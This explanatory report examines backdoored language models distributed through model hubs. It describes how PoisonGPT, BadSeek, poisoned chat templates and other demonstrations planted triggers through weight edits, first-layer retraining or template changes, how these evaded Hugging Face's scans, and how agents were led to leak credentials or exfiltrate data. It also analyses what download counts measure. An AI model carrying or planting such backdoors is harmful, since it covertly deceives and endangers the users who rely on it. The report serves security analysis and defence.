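# What uploaded backdoor demonstrations prove about real language-model supply-chain exposure

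## Backdoored models, model hubs and the steps from upload to harm

A backdoored language model behaves normally until it receives a particular input, then does something that its maker chose and its user did not. Since 2023, when PoisonGPT became the first well-known case, researchers and security companies have deliberately built such models, uploaded them to public download sites and then announced what they had done. They do this to show that someone with worse intentions could do the same. Anyone who runs a downloaded model may be in danger, but a backdoored model does no harm just by being on a website, and whether it ever does depends mostly on what happens after the upload.

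### Weights, hubs and one line of code

When developers download a language model, they mostly get its weights, the numbers (often billions) that the model learned in training and that determine how it behaves. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes them as "large tables of numbers", which need code to turn them into answers. Few developers can afford to train a large model from scratch, so they start from weights that someone else has published, usually on a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload or download models. The main hub belongs to the company Hugging Face, which counts more than two million models there.

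Fetching one takes a single line of code. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to the company's software library, gives this example:

`AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf")`

The part before the slash names the account, here that of Meta, which trained the model, and the part after it names the model. Hugging Face's *Downloading models* gives a shorter version for the command line, `hf download` followed by the same kind of address. Nothing else in the line identifies the source. If the developer copies the line from a web page that names a different account, or mistypes the account name and an account with the mistyped name exists, the same command fetches a stranger's file and works just as well.

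Many people have good reason to use a stranger's file, because the weights from the official publisher (the hub account of the organisation that trained the model) are often too big for their hardware. They look instead for a quantized model, a copy that stores each weight at lower precision and needs much less memory. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), model developers typically release full-precision weights, and the community relies on repackagers to convert them. Repackagers are third parties who convert or compress a model and upload the result under their own accounts. Most of them use GGUF, a format that packs the whole model into one file. Fogel and colleagues found that GGUF files made up about 89.5% of the quantized models on Hugging Face in April 2026.

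### Backdoors and triggers

Suppose a company uses a language model to read its incoming email and flag fraud. The model does this well, except that it marks every message from one domain as safe, even fraudulent ones. That exception is a backdoor, and the sender's domain is its trigger, the input that activates it. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post, describes deliberately training a model, BadSeek, to have this flaw. The company could test the model on ten thousand archived emails and find nothing wrong if none of them came from that domain.

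Backdoored models predate today's language models. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described them for image classifiers. The attacker's model must reach whatever accuracy the user demands on the user's own test data, or the user will reject it. It must also give a different answer from an honestly trained model on any input with a secret property chosen by the attacker. The paper's street-sign detector met both conditions fairly well. It mistook stop signs with a yellow square stuck on them for speed-limit signs about 90% of the time, while its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained detector.

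Microsoft describes a backdoored language model as one that has learned to behave in a particular way when it sees a trigger phrase. Microsoft's researchers found that fragments of the phrase often worked too, and that in some models a single token (a word or part of one) was enough.

### Weight backdoors and malicious code

The email filter has a weight backdoor because its flaw is entirely in its numerical weights. Malicious code in a model repository, by contrast, is ordinary malware distributed with a model. It runs when the user loads the model or follows the set-up instructions, and it attacks the computer regardless of what the model would have answered.

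Which of these an attacker can use depends partly on the file format. Many models come as pickle files. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer carries out when it opens the file, and these can include running any code the uploader likes. PyTorch's *Safetensors* points out that loading a safetensors file cannot run code, because the file holds only numbers. Moving from pickle to safetensors therefore blocks a good deal of malware but not weight backdoors, which are also only numbers.

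The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse malicious code in a model file with malicious behaviour in the model itself. *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, from the software security company JFrog, is about pickle files, and the "backdoor" is a program that gives a remote attacker control of the victim's machine. A survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), uses "malicious model weights" on public hubs to mean pickle files that run code, though two sentences later it notes that safetensors does not prevent malicious model behaviour.

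The distinction between malware and weight backdoors matters because people use evidence on malware, which is much easier to collect, as evidence on backdoored models in general. The best recent count comes from Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. They ran 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between late March and early May 2026 and recorded what each one did to the machine it ran on. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and describe two as real-world malware. But their detector looks for actions like opening a network connection or launching a program. A backdoored model that lets a fraudulent email through does neither, so the detector would miss it. The low count is therefore almost no evidence about whether weight backdoors are rare or common.

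A backdoor can also hide in the chat template, which fits neither description. The template is a short program in a GGUF file that arranges the conversation into the layout the model expects. Fogel and colleagues altered templates to add a hidden instruction to the conversation whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They left the weights unchanged, and a virus scanner would find nothing to flag in the file. The effect on the user is much like that of a weight backdoor, but a template is readable text, so a careful user can compare it with the original.

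### From upload to harm

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) divides a backdoor attack into two stages, injection and activation. This describes laboratory attacks well, since one person plants the backdoor and then types the trigger, but it omits how the model reaches anyone else. The threat model in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that the defender has already downloaded the poisoned model. That assumption is reasonable for testing a detection method, but it is not evidence that such downloads happen.

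Gu and colleagues were more careful on this point in 2017 than many of their successors. They conceded that their attack might be of little concern if people rarely reused other people's models, so they studied how users locate, download and retrain models, a process they called the "model supply chain". They examined the most popular source at the time, a wiki with 39 models. Anyone could edit the wiki to add a model or redirect a link. One model's published checksum (a short code that lets a user confirm a file is the intended one) did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. The model's author had probably forgotten to update the checksum, but the lack of comment suggests that an attack of that sort could have gone unnoticed for some time.

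For a model on a hub today the chain has eight steps. An attacker must build the poisoned model and host it. A user must then find it, choose it, let it through whatever checks there are, and deploy it. Finally the deployed model must meet its trigger, and the result must do harm. Exposure is the chance that a given user or organisation comes to run a poisoned model in a setting where it can do harm, and it is the product of one probability per step:

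Exposure = P(built) × P(hosted | built) × P(found | hosted) × P(chosen | found) × P(passes checks | chosen) × P(deployed | passes checks) × P(triggered | deployed) × P(harm | triggered)

The upright bar means "given that", and each factor is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. The formula is therefore the chain rule of probability, which does not assume that the steps are independent. It requires a fixed user, a fixed period (say a year), one particular poisoned model, and an attacker who is actually trying. The table defines the factors and gives two sets of invented values.

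| Step | The factor is the chance that, after the steps above it, ... | Unknown account | Trusted repackager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | the attacker makes a model with a working backdoor | 1 | 1 |
| Host | the hub accepts the upload, its own scans included, and keeps it available | 1 | 1 |
| Be found | the user comes across this upload | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| Be chosen | the user downloads it rather than an alternative | 0.02 | 0.6 |
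| Pass checks | the user's own scans and tests do not lead to its rejection | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Be deployed | the user puts it to real use with the backdoor still working | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Meet the trigger | the trigger turns up in the inputs the model receives | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Do harm | the triggered output causes damage before anyone or anything stops it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Exposure** | the product of all eight | **0.000000045** | **0.10** |

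In the "unknown account" column, a developer is browsing a hub of two million models, one of which is a poisoned upload from an unknown account, with a rare phrase as its trigger. Hosting is certain, but the exposure is still only about one in 22 million. In the other column, a small firm has taken its quantized models from the same repackager for a year, and an attacker takes over the repackager's account and poisons the next release. The backdoor fires whenever someone asks for code that handles passwords, which happens often at this firm, and the exposure is about one in ten. Building, hosting and passing checks have the same values in both columns. Finding and choosing together account for a factor of 27,000 in the difference.

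The formula also shows why malware is a poor stand-in for a weight backdoor. Malicious code runs on loading, so it needs neither real deployment nor a trigger, and someone who tries a model for five minutes out of curiosity is already a victim. Setting those two factors to one in the "unknown account" column makes the exposure 200 times larger. (Against that, scanners have a much better chance of catching malware, which would bring the "pass checks" factor down.)

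Such a formula is easy to fill in incorrectly from real data. Suppose one developer in ten would pick a model from an unknown account, and one in ten runs no checks. These may well be the same careless people, in which case one in ten would do both, not the one in a hundred that multiplying the two shares gives. The formula needs the share who skip checks among those who would choose the poisoned model, and a survey of developers in general does not measure that.

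An attack can also succeed when each user's exposure is tiny. At one in 22 million, an attacker with 22 million potential victims can expect about one success, which is enough for some attackers. A thousand such uploads would raise each user's exposure to about one in 22,000, though the increase would be smaller if the uploads competed for the same users' attention.

The ease of building a backdoor affects how many attempts are made. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a backdoor that took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) used no training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a plain English instruction and the weights of a small language model that sorts news articles by subject, but did not let it run the model or see any training data. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.02% of the weights. The small model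 then classified all 1,710 test articles as sport when the word "flag" was added at the end, while its accuracy on ordinary articles fell only from 94.79% to 94.50%. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on two small image classifiers. The other four language models in the study succeeded on only some of the three targets, all of which were small. Still, building a backdoor seems unlikely to be much of an obstacle.

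Hosting a backdoored model is not an obstacle either. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with poisoned templates to Hugging Face and report that none of its automated scans flagged them. A successful demonstration is therefore good evidence that the first two factors are close to one for an attacker who tries. It leaves six factors open, and the remaining questions are what evidence exists on those and which users it applies to.

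## What the public demonstrations built and hosted

### PoisonGPT

In July 2023 the company Mithril Security announced that it had put a poisoned model on Hugging Face. *PoisonGPT*, the company's account by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how they changed the answer to one question in GPT-J-6B, an open model with about six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person to set foot on the moon. They asked readers to imagine a school that downloads the model to teach history without suspecting anything.

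They used Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which changes a single fact in a finished model without retraining it. A language model handles text as vectors (lists of numbers), and each of its layers multiplies these by tables of weights. ROME treats one such table, W, as a kind of address book. By the time the model has processed the words "first man who landed on the moon", it has produced a vector k that stands for that subject, and the product Wk carries information about the subject on to the later layers. The editor first finds a vector v that would lead those layers to produce "Yuri Gagarin", and then replaces W with a new table:

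W′ = W + u wᵀ, where u = v − Wk and wᵀk = 1

Multiplying W′ by k gives v, so the subject now leads to Gagarin. For any other subject, with vector j, the result changes by u times the number wᵀj. ROME computes w so that this number is close to zero for most text, so most other answers hardly change. "Rank-one" refers to the added table u wᵀ, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. In GPT-J-6B the edited table has about 67 million entries, roughly 1% of the model, but the two vectors that define the change contain only about 20,000 numbers in total.

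The edit can also affect other subjects. If wᵀj were 0.3 for "second man who landed on the moon" (an invented figure), that subject would receive 30% of the shift, which may or may not be enough to change the answer. The edit also works in only one direction, as Kevin Meng and colleagues noted when they introduced ROME in 2022. Changing who was first on the moon does not change what the model produces about Neil Armstrong, because Armstrong's name leads to a different vector. A pupil who asked the school's chatbot what Armstrong was famous for would probably still have got the right answer.

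Huynh and Hardouin report one measurement, a 0.1% difference in accuracy between the original and altered models on ToxiGen, a benchmark that tests whether a model can recognise hateful statements about minority groups. They argued that if Hugging Face required a minimum score before accepting a model, the altered copy would pass wherever the original did. That seems right except in borderline cases, and a broader benchmark would have helped only if it included a question about the moon landing. But a hate-speech benchmark is an odd choice for testing whether editing one historical fact has changed others. The post supports its claim that the other facts stayed the same only with the general properties of ROME and one correct answer to a different question.

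The lookalike name made this a supply-chain attack. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's own administrators upload to EleutherAI's account, so Mithril opened a new account, "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page there told visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention the false fact. Anyone who read the page would have known they were in the wrong place, so the attack could only have worked on people who never saw it, such as developers who mistyped the name in their code.

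People had downloaded the model just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Mithril's chief executive, Daniel Huynh, told Vice that the downloaders were probably people who knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it. He thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone had dropped the "h" by accident and begun using the model unknowingly, and "rather unlikely" that anyone had put it into production. Huynh and Hardouin had already written in the original post that defending against the false name "isn't difficult", because the trick relies on a user's mistake, and they listed impersonation as an optional part of the attack.

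They suggested that a well-funded organisation could push a poisoned model to the top of Hugging Face's leaderboard, where it could spread misinformation worldwide or put backdoors into the code that programmers get from AI assistants. That attack would be much more serious than PoisonGPT, but also much harder, because the attacker would need a model better than everyone else's. PoisonGPT used GPT-J-6B, which Huynh described to Vice as "not very powerful", so few people in 2023 had much reason to choose any copy of it.

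On hosting, PoisonGPT is better evidence. Mithril had been in touch with Hugging Face beforehand but did not tell it that the upload was coming, so the company had no special reason to look. By Huynh and Hardouin's account, Hugging Face disabled the repository because they had publicly admitted that the model was malicious. An attacker would not make that admission. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that deliberately deceptive content broke the company's rules, but agreed that the best available ways of examining models could miss important parts of their behaviour. (Tousignant also described Mithril's framing as an advertisement, since the company was promoting a product for certifying how a model was trained.)

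### BadSeek

Shrivu Shankar released BadSeek in February 2025 without disguising it, putting the weights on Hugging Face under a personal account with "badseek" in the model's name. In the post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, Shankar invited readers to download the weights and try to spot the backdoor. The post was a reply to the common view at the time that a Chinese model such as DeepSeek R1 posed little risk if people ran it on their own computers.

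BadSeek began as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Besides marking fraudulent emails from Shankar's domain as safe, it adds a line to web pages it writes. That line makes visitors' browsers load a script from the same domain. An attacker who controlled such a domain could use the script to record what visitors typed, including passwords or bank details.

The method differs a good deal from the one behind PoisonGPT. Developers who build on a language model usually give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before anything the user types. Shankar prepared pairs of system prompts, each with an ordinary version and a version that contained a malicious instruction. Shankar then retrained only the model's first layer, so that it turned the ordinary prompt into the numbers that the original layer would have produced from the malicious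 one. If f is the original first layer, f′ the retrained one, p the ordinary prompt and p⁺ the malicious one, the training aimed for

f′(p) ≈ f(p⁺)

The later layers are unchanged, so they respond roughly as if the developer had asked for the backdoor. So little training was enough because the original model could already follow an instruction to add a script, and the first layer only had to supply that instruction. Shankar did not need to write any examples of malicious web pages. The finished model has the same number of weights as the original and runs on the same code, a condition Shankar imposed to make the exploit more believable.

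Such a backdoor is only about as dependable as an instruction, however, and a model may ignore an instruction or mention it. Shankar, posting as sshh12, announced the project in *BadSeek*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, and offered a live version to try. One tester used prompts copied from the blog post, asked for a page where users could enter their bank information, and found no trace of the malicious domain in the code. Another asked for a simple login form and did get the script, but the model added a note that it had included the script "as per your requirement". The tester had not asked for the script, but the later layers received a signal as if someone had, which is presumably why the note appeared.

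These two forum reports cannot establish a failure rate, and the first tester may have set something up incorrectly. Shankar's post does not give a success rate either, only examples of the backdoor working, so readers cannot tell whether it triggers nearly always or just often. Shankar did acknowledge another weakness, which is that asking BadSeek for its instructions exposes the malicious one. Shankar considers this trivial to train away, which is plausible, but the demonstration did not include that training.

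The backdoor might work even if the model's output looked suspicious. One participant in the thread replied that plenty of programmers will click "Apply" without reading the details. Shankar argues in the post that malicious code can do its damage on a developer's own machine, or in a test environment, before any colleague reviews it. A more careful attacker could also choose something much less visible than an unexplained script, such as a one-letter error in the name of a software package. These arguments are reasonable, but everyone who tried BadSeek through the thread knew in advance that it had a backdoor, so their experience provides little evidence of how an unsuspecting programmer would behave.

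BadSeek is weak evidence about hosting because it shows only that someone can upload a backdoored model to Hugging Face under a name that more or less announces the backdoor. A hub might well tolerate that as research and still remove a deceptive upload. In Shankar's own worst case, an intelligence agency works with a big technology company, or infiltrates Hugging Face, to put backdoored weights into a model that is already popular. The agency then doesn't have to attract users, but it does have to get into the popular repository. That is the difficult part, and BadSeek doesn't show how difficult it is.

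### Poisoned chat templates

The chat-template study of 2026 produces an effect similar to BadSeek's without changing the weights. A chat model receives a conversation as one long string, and each time the user sends a message, the template labels who wrote each part. Users rarely have reason to look at the template.

Fogel and colleagues describe a downloadable model as a pair (θ, T), where θ is the weights and T is the template. Their attacker distributes (θ, T′) instead. For a conversation m, a trigger phrase τ and a hidden instruction π, the poisoned template does the following:

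T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The hidden instruction is inserted before the developer's system prompt, where models are most likely to follow it. Without the trigger phrase, the output is identical to the unmodified template's, so ordinary testing could not reveal a difference. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a program that may have hundreds, and it requires no training, no graphics processor and no knowledge of the model's internals.

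Since the weights θ are the same in both pairs, the backdoor is in the template. Restoring the original template therefore removes it completely, while retraining the weights and keeping the template leaves it in place. The template is also readable, so Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, an account of the research for the security company Pillar, calls the barrier to detection practical rather than technical, because people do not yet treat templates as something they need to read.

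This is by far the most extensively measured of the demonstrations here. The researchers tested 18 models from seven families. When the trigger appeared, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. With a different hidden instruction, the models inserted a web address of the attacker's choosing more than 80% of the time. Fogel, writing in February 2026 about an earlier version of the study, put that rate above 90%. Results varied by less than 5% across four programs for running models. The wrong answers were convincing. Asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model correctly answered "a priest" without the trigger and "a medical doctor" with it. Models that did better on tests of following instructions tended to be easier to attack, as expected, since the attack consists of an instruction.

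Fogel and colleagues then tested agents, which are models with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. In 3,868 test runs across two benchmarks, poisoned templates made agents misuse their tools, and none of the benchmarks' defences stopped them. Those defences look for suspicious instructions in what users type and in the documents an agent reads, but the template adds its instruction later. The researchers also attacked BrowserUse and OpenHands, two agent programs used outside the laboratory, and got them to leak credentials and write poisoned code. This came closer to actual harm than PoisonGPT or BadSeek did. However, the researchers installed the poisoned model themselves, so they were testing what happens after a victim has mistakenly installed one.

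Only the upload part of the study involved a real hub. The files passed Hugging Face's scans, which Fogel reports included those run with outside security companies' scanners. This is stronger evidence on hosting than PoisonGPT provides, because it identifies the scans that the files passed. The scanners were looking mostly for files that run dangerous code when loaded, so a poisoned template would be expected to pass, but it was useful to confirm this.

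The study does not establish that anyone would have chosen the files. The researchers require only that an attacker can publish on a platform "from which victims will download", so they assume that victims will download what the attacker publishes. They support this assumption by pointing out that users take high download counts as a sign of safety. That habit would help an attacker who had taken over an established account, but at first it would hurt a new upload, which has no downloads.

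Fogel left open how common tampered templates were outside the laboratory and whether other file formats had the same weakness. Düzgün (2026) partly answers both questions in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. Düzgün found attackers using poisoned templates on Hugging Face in November 2026, and classed the study by Fogel and colleagues as laboratory work with test models. Düzgün also points out that models in the safetensors and PyTorch formats come with the same kind of template in a separate file. Avoiding GGUF therefore doesn't protect users, though a separate text file is easier to open and read.

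### Paxton-Fear's ten examples

Katie Paxton-Fear's demonstration of July 2026 received wide coverage, mostly because it cost so little. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), Paxton-Fear lectures on security at Manchester Metropolitan University and is a security advocate for Semgrep, which makes tools for finding flaws in code. The original report appears to be Paxton-Fear's thread on X. Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026) links to the thread and gives a fairly full account of the experiment.

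Paxton-Fear first used extra training to make a harmless change to an open model, so that it wrote code in a different style. The model kept to the new style even when directly told to go back to the old one. Paxton-Fear then trained it on ten examples of a more dangerous behavior, and it began to regularly produce code with a vulnerability that could let an outsider run commands on the machine running the code. The behavior carried over to new requests and to subjects the examples had not covered. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Paxton-Fear also found that large models were easier to alter this way than small ones.

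Antipov describes the training, cost and results of Paxton-Fear's experiment but does not mention uploading the model. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), an automatic digest of the news coverage, connects the experiment with Hugging Face only in general terms, saying that people trust the site and an attacker could exploit that trust. It does not report that Paxton-Fear put a model there. On this evidence, the demonstration ended when the training did, and it should not count as a test of hosting or of any later stage. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, says the experiment exposes how easily someone can secretly compromise such systems "without detection", but nobody else could have detected the compromise if the model never left Paxton-Fear's hands.

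ThreatCluster also misstates the result in its digest, saying that Paxton-Fear manipulated a model "to execute remote code", which sounds as though the model attacked a computer. According to Antipov, the model wrote insecure code. For that to hurt anyone, a programmer would have to accept the code and put it into a working system, and an attacker would then have to find the system and exploit the flaw.

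This also may not have been a backdoor in the sense of hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger. Antipov calls it one but mentions no trigger, and the model seems to have produced vulnerable code across the board. If a model writes insecure code for everyone, the attacker does not need a user to enter a particular phrase. But any user who ran a security scanner over a few dozen of its answers would have a fair chance of noticing the pattern, whereas ordinary testing would miss a flaw like the one in BadSeek's email filter. Ten examples may be enough to make a model write insecure code in general, but the experiment as Antipov describes it does not show whether ten would be enough to make it do so only when triggered.

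The coverage also gave little sense of how far this was from any known attack. Semgrep acknowledged in its essay *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (10 July 2026) that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It also argued that there is no reliable way to find such a backdoor. If that is right, the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

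### Other demonstrations of 2026

Several other teams built backdoored models in 2026, and their work mostly adds to the evidence on the first step. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* is the most informative because it covered five open models with different designs. The experimenter trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that modifies an existing model, to put a potentially malicious change into any file from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Every output on a kernel file contained the change, and the models behaved normally on every other task the experimenter tried, so the method does not depend on a quirk of one model.

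Averaging across all users gives a misleading picture of the risk from AISLE's trigger. Most users will never ask a model to edit the Linux kernel, so they have practically no chance of meeting the trigger, but a kernel developer is almost certain to meet it. A flaw that got into the kernel could affect a very large number of machines. A narrow trigger also makes the model harder to catch, since so few people will ever see it misbehave. The attacker still has to get a kernel developer to choose the poisoned model, and a narrow trigger doesn't help with that.

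Other demonstrations focus on agents. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) disputes the assumption that companies keep their data safe by running Chinese models on their own machines. A backdoored model acting as an agent can misuse its tools from inside the company. Antipov describes a model that Kaplan, head of AI security at the company Origin, built to demonstrate this. While working on drug development, it secretly sent out confidential data through the email tool it had for its ordinary duties. A filter on incoming text would not have caught this, because no malicious web page or document was involved. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), research from Microsoft, discusses how poisoned training data and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. Chaos Labs' title, *We Backdoored an Open Model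 in One Day*, indicates how long its backdoor took to make.

### The steps each demonstration tested

The table shows which of the eight steps from upload to harm each of the four main demonstrations tested. Each step after the first counts as tested only if its outcome depended on someone or something outside the demonstrators' control, such as a hub's scanner or a stranger's decision.

| Step | PoisonGPT (2023) | BadSeek (2025) | Chat templates, Fogel and colleagues (2026) | Paxton-Fear (2026) |
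|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Yes: one false fact | Yes: two behaviours, with no success rate | Yes: 18 models, with success rates | Yes: ten examples, under $100 |
| Host | Tested: stayed up until Mithril disclosed it | Tested weakly: openly labelled | Tested: no scan flagged the files | No upload reported |
| Be found | Lookalike name, with no sign that it misled anyone | Not tested: publicly announced | Not tested | Not tested |
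| Be chosen | Just over 40 downloads, probably by people who knew | Not tested: testers knew | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pass checks | Not tested on users: Mithril ran one benchmark | Not tested on unsuspecting users: one tester saw the model mention the script | Tested on the benchmarks' defences, but not on users | Not tested |
| Be deployed | Not tested | Not tested: demonstration site only | Not tested: the researchers installed the agents | Not tested |
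| Meet the trigger | Not tested: Mithril asked the question | Not tested: testers used known prompts | Not tested: the researchers supplied the phrase | No trigger reported |
| Do harm | None reported | None reported | Only in the researchers' own set-ups | None reported |

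## What download counts measure

PoisonGPT's total of just over 40 downloads is the only figure from the main demonstrations that bears on whether anyone would choose a poisoned model. But Hugging Face's counter records requests for files and can go up without anyone new receiving the model, so fewer than 40 people may have a copy.

### The counting rules

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts only requests for a "query file", so that fetching a model whose weights are split into ten files doesn't add ten downloads. By default the query file is `config.json`, a small text file that describes the model's design, though the makers of a software library can register a different rule for models that use it. For GGUF models, the site instead counts every GGUF file, so copying a whole repository with 12 quantized versions adds 12 downloads. Hugging Face considers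 this rare, since most people take a single file.

Both GET and HEAD requests count as downloads. A GET request fetches the file, while a HEAD request retrieves only details about it, such as its size. Programs often send HEAD requests to check whether their stored copy is up to date. A server that loads the same stored model every morning can therefore add a download each time without fetching the weights again.

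According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, download figures "are not deduplicated by user". To count distinct downloaders, a publisher needs request logs, which Hugging Face sells as an add-on to one of its business plans. The logs replace each account or internet address with a scrambled code, so the publisher can tell that a visitor came back but not who the visitor was. Some other software repositories publish a better figure for free. Bioconductor, which distributes software for biologists, lists the number of distinct internet addresses beside downloads, and its *Download stats for annotation package scAnnotatR.models* (2025) shows 25 downloads from 12 addresses that March.

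According to Hugging Face's *Download Analytics*, an organisation can see how much data each of its members has downloaded, but not from which repositories. A company that learns a model was poisoned therefore cannot use these figures to find out whether its staff downloaded it.

Even the all-time totals can fall. In June 2026, a user who took regular snapshots reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) that the total for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had fallen from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. The total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by 10.4% over the same period. Someone replied in the thread that this was a known issue the team was working on.

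### Downloads without new users

Automated tests are a large source of overcounting. Developers commonly run tests whenever they change their code, and tests of software that works with language models often download a small one. *tiny-random-OPTForCausalLM*, a model in Hugging Face's own testing account, showed 316,506 downloads in a month and no likes. Its weights are random, so nobody would use it to produce text. The tests for DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, contacted the hub so often that it sometimes refused their requests, and the developers removed some of those calls in *Avoid HF Hub access in CPU unit test setup*.

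The hub itself can add to a model's download count. In an old forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the user jodiak reported 11 downloads of a private model that jodiak had uploaded but never used. The person who replied attributed them to Hugging Face's hosted service for trying out models, which had loaded the model and raised the counter, and offered to look into excluding such traffic. Eleven downloads would be negligible for a popular model but about a quarter of PoisonGPT's total.

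Coding agents are a newer source of traffic, and Hugging Face has reported tens of millions of requests from them so far. Not all of these requests are downloads, but those that are may still indicate exposure. If an agent picks a poisoned model for its user's project, the user may run that model without ever having seen its page.

People also inflate counts on purpose. Under the published rules, a script that repeatedly requested `config.json` would raise a model's count unless Hugging Face noticed and filtered it out. AI World mentions users who download a model repeatedly to make it look popular. Attackers have the same incentive. Glitchwire's *A fake OpenAI model hit #1 on Hugging Face* reports that a fake OpenAI repository collected roughly 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, and that the security company HiddenLayer suspects the count was artificially inflated.

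A model's download count can be far higher than the number of people who use it. As an extreme example, The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's mid-year report, gives 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into vectors so programs can compare their meanings. That is about 85 downloads a second. The model is widely used, but most of those downloads presumably came from machines loading it again.

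### Users without downloads

The count can also be far too low. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of about 1,500 leading open language models, points out that a company can download a model to its own servers once and never return to the hub. Cloud services may also keep their own copies for customers. Running a model from a local copy is routine. *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment*, a support thread for a popular program that runs language models, explains how to load a model from a local folder and stop the program from contacting the internet.

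Download counts can mislead about harm because they don't measure how much a model is used. A bank that downloads a poisoned model once and uses it to answer a million customers adds one download, while a student who reloads it 50 times out of curiosity can add as many as 50.

Copies cause a further undercount. Lambert and Brand note that people also get models from other hubs, such as ModelScope, and Hugging Face does not count those downloads. A model's own count also excludes downloads of copies that others have converted and repackaged. If a backdoor survives the conversion, the original upload might show a few dozen downloads while a popular quantized copy carries the backdoor to thousands of users.

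A download count of zero also doesn't prove that nobody has fetched the weights. According to a reply in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, the counter may stay at zero if the repository has no recognised query file.

These errors do not cancel out predictably, so no single correction factor can convert download counts into user counts. Tests and repeated loading mostly inflate the counts of small, well-established models, while the undercount is worst for models that a few large organisations run on their own machines.

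### Cleaning the data

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) make the most careful attempt at a correction in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. The team, which includes several Hugging Face employees, used the company's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day for each model and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. In their main analysis, they also counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

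The age limit deals with traffic like that of OPT-125M, a small language model that Meta released in 2022. The tests for vLLM, the program in the support thread, download OPT-125M automatically, although hardly anyone uses it for anything else. Counting each user once per day reduces this traffic but does not remove it, because the tests run again the next day. The age limit removes all of this traffic once the model is a year old. However, it also removes every genuine user of an older model, and it does not remove test downloads of newer models.

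Cleaning the data greatly reduces download totals. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* found 36.45 billion downloads for 50 accounts in October 2025. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion for 851,000 models after deduplication. The 200-download threshold explains little of the gap, since the models it excluded had only 2.4% of downloads. Most of the gap presumably comes from users who requested the same model many times in a day.

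AI World describes the cleaned figures as counting one download per user, but the limit applies per day, so someone who loads a model on 100 different days counts 100 times. A later revision of *Economies of Open Intelligence* defends this choice by arguing that repeated activity across days is often the best available sign of continuing use. That is fair for comparing how much people use different models, but it does not help much with estimating how many people a poisoned model has reached.

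The revision also tests the age limit by removing it and by tightening it to six months. Both versions show the same broad pattern, in which downloads became less concentrated on a few models and then more concentrated again in 2025. That is good evidence for a claim about the whole hub, but it provides little evidence about the accuracy of any one model's count. The researchers call downloads "at best proxies for real usage".

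The published figures also seem inconsistent. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in 2025. A year later, according to the AI Wire, 85.6% of 2.96 million models had fewer than 200, which leaves about 426,000 with 200 or more. Lifetime download totals should not fall, so unless publishers deleted hundreds of thousands of fairly popular models, the two analyses must have counted differently.

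For data up to July 2025, Lambert and Brand instead filtered out spikes, which they identified as days when a model's downloads were far outside its usual range. They warn that tests, bots and repeated pulls inflate the totals, particularly for small models. The effect may be stronger for models with unusual designs, they add, because developers use a small example of each design in their tests. They still report that all the available usage data is "strongly correlated" with downloads, but give no coefficient.

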